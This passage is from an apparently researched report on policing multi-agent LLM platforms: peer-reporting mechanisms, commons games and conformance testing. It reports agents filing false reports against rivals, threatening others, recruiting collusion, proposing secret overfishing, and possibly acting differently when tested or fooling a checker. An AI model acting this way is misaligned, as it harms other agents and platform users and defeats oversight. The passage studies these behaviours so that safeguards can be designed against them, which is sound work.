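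| Mechanism | Fine-tuned: social | Fine-tuned: chatbot | Fine-tuned: fishing | Told to abuse reports: social | Told to abuse reports: chatbot | Told to abuse reports: fishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 1.34 | 1.36 | 0.92 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 3.00 | 6.83 | 2.45 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.63 | 1.62 | 1.56 |
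| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.94 | 1.83 | 2.23 |

Backfire works best against agents that constantly file false reports, because they soon remove themselves. It does badly when the difference between good and bad agents is smaller, since a good agent that makes one honest mistake is also removed. EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of simulation and type of bad agent, so it is the safest choice when the kind of agents on a platform is not known in advance.

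Under RepVote, a new agent's reputation is 2/3, high enough for its report alone to trigger a check. One false report lowers it to 1/2. A dishonest agent can restore its reputation by mixing in accurate reports, but EscRepVote makes this increasingly difficult. The table shows how many accurate reports an agent needs to keep its original reputation.

| False reports | RepVote | Fixed triple penalty | EscRepVote |
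|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 10 | 30 | 90 |
| 10 | 20 | 60 | 330 |

Some of the differences between mechanisms may be due to chance. Ye and Steinhardt ran each combination eight times. When they repeated EscRepVote with four runs and the same settings, its score against fine-tuned agents in the social media simulation was 3.40 instead of 2.76. The finding that naive reporting invites abuse is better supported, because it also appeared with a different underlying model, GPT-OSS-120B.

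The scores also measure only which agents were removed, not whether violations became rarer, which matters most to a platform. Agents saw a list of those removed but were not told directly whose reports had failed the check, so EscRepVote probably worked by ignoring false reporters rather than by teaching them to stop. Ye and Steinhardt add that a clever agent could try to fool the checker, which they did not test.

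### Sharing a limited resource

Experiments with economic games give a similar picture of agents left to manage a resource themselves. The game in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) shows why sharing a resource is difficult. Ten players share a pool of 100 units, and each may take up to 10. Whatever they leave is tripled and divided equally. A player who takes one more unit gains 1 and loses only 0.3 from their share of the remainder, so everyone is tempted to take 10. Each player ends with 10 if they all do this, compared with 30 if they all take nothing.

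*Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) summarises the main results so far. In GovSim, the 2024 simulation on which Ye and Steinhardt based their lake, most groups of language-model agents failed to preserve the resource. In later experiments, better reasoning did not reliably produce cooperation, and capable models sometimes failed to coordinate even when coordination required no sacrifice.

How agents behave in a shared task depends partly on who made the model. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) compared seven families of models in a game where players contribute to a common fund and can pay to punish others. It found four types of behaviour, and the models built for longer reasoning cooperated less. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) also found systematic differences between models in a game about a shared resource. A resource open to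 everyone would bring these types together, so a stable group of one maker's agents is weak evidence about how a mixture would behave.

Sanctions, which help people cooperate, did not help the agents in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026). When people play the game, the chance to punish others raises last-round contributions by about twelve tokens. The language models showed no such gain at any size tested. They tended to punish the most conspicuous contributors, and some did so from the first round, before anyone had a record. The word used for the punishment did not explain the result, and the cost of punishing lowered cooperation further.

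Communication alone doesn't solve the problem either. Ye and Steinhardt's agents could send messages, and a few bad agents used them to threaten rivals, recruit others for false reports or propose secret overfishing. Peer enforcement seems to need an outside check on the enforcers. The villagers Ostrom studied had that check because they knew one another.

### Does a conformance test predict a learned agent's behaviour?

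Grid codes already cover inverters whose software is secret, which gives some reason for optimism about norms for learned systems. Mazilu and colleagues likewise found Orca's unfairness purely by measuring its traffic. A platform could test an agent's request rate or its response to an overload message in the same way, whichever model the agent used.

But a test predicts an agent's future behaviour only if the agent keeps responding as it did in the test, and there are three reasons to doubt that it will.

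The agent's behaviour may depend on circumstances the test left out, as Orca's did on which flow started first. Hand-written controllers can also behave this way. BBRv3, for example, went from dominating CUBIC to sharing with it when the buffer grew. But engineers can usually trace such a change in a hand-written controller to a rule. Mazilu and colleagues could attribute BBRv3's collapse under random losses to a fixed threshold of 2 per cent, but could only conjecture why Sage became more aggressive against more competitors. Without knowing the reason, it is hard to predict which untested conditions will cause trouble.

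An update may also change the agent, sometimes unpredictably. Ye and Steinhardt's agents, fine-tuned on bad medical advice and insecure code, produced false reports about competitors' advertising. A maker that retested only the functions it meant to change would have missed this. The remedy is to repeat the whole test after every update, which automation can make practical. Testing an algorithm under all 408 conditions took He and colleagues about seven hours, and a statistical method for choosing the most informative conditions cut the time by up to 88 per cent, to less than an hour. That method estimates average performance, though, and a norm on stability has to cover the worst cases.

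Finally, an agent may behave differently because it is being tested. A language model could respond to signs in its input that its surroundings are artificial, and more tests of the same kind would not reveal this. Neither Mazilu and colleagues nor Ye and Steinhardt looked for the effect, so their results do not show how large it might be. Recording behaviour in real use is a better safeguard. American solar plants, for example, must now have disturbance recorders.

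### Limits that need no prediction

The best reply to all three doubts is to have the medium enforce the limit. A router that gives each flow its own queue does not need to identify whether a sender is running CUBIC, Orca or code written by a language model. If the lake in the fishing simulation allowed each of 20 agents only 11 fish a round, the total would be 220, below the 225 the lake can replace, and no agent could cause a collapse however it had been trained. The lake's operator would have to know how many agents there were and prevent one owner from registering several, but would not have to predict the agents' behavior.

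This works where the harm comes from a quantity that the medium can count, such as packets, fish or requests. A post with an invented product claim takes up no more space than an honest one, so a limit on posts cannot separate them. Someone has to judge the content, and the judge makes mistakes. In the chatbot simulation, gpt-5-mini flagged 498 agents as violators, but the more expensive judge did not flag 60 of them. The more expensive judge flagged 548 agents, and gpt-5-mini missed 110 of those.

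A platform can still use simple limits to contain the effect of bad judgements. It could cap the number of reports an agent may file each round, which would have stopped one agent from reporting 63 rivals at once. It could also suspend a reported agent briefly instead of removing it permanently. However, a cap also restrains an honest agent on a platform full of violators, and a short suspension lets a deceptive advertiser return.
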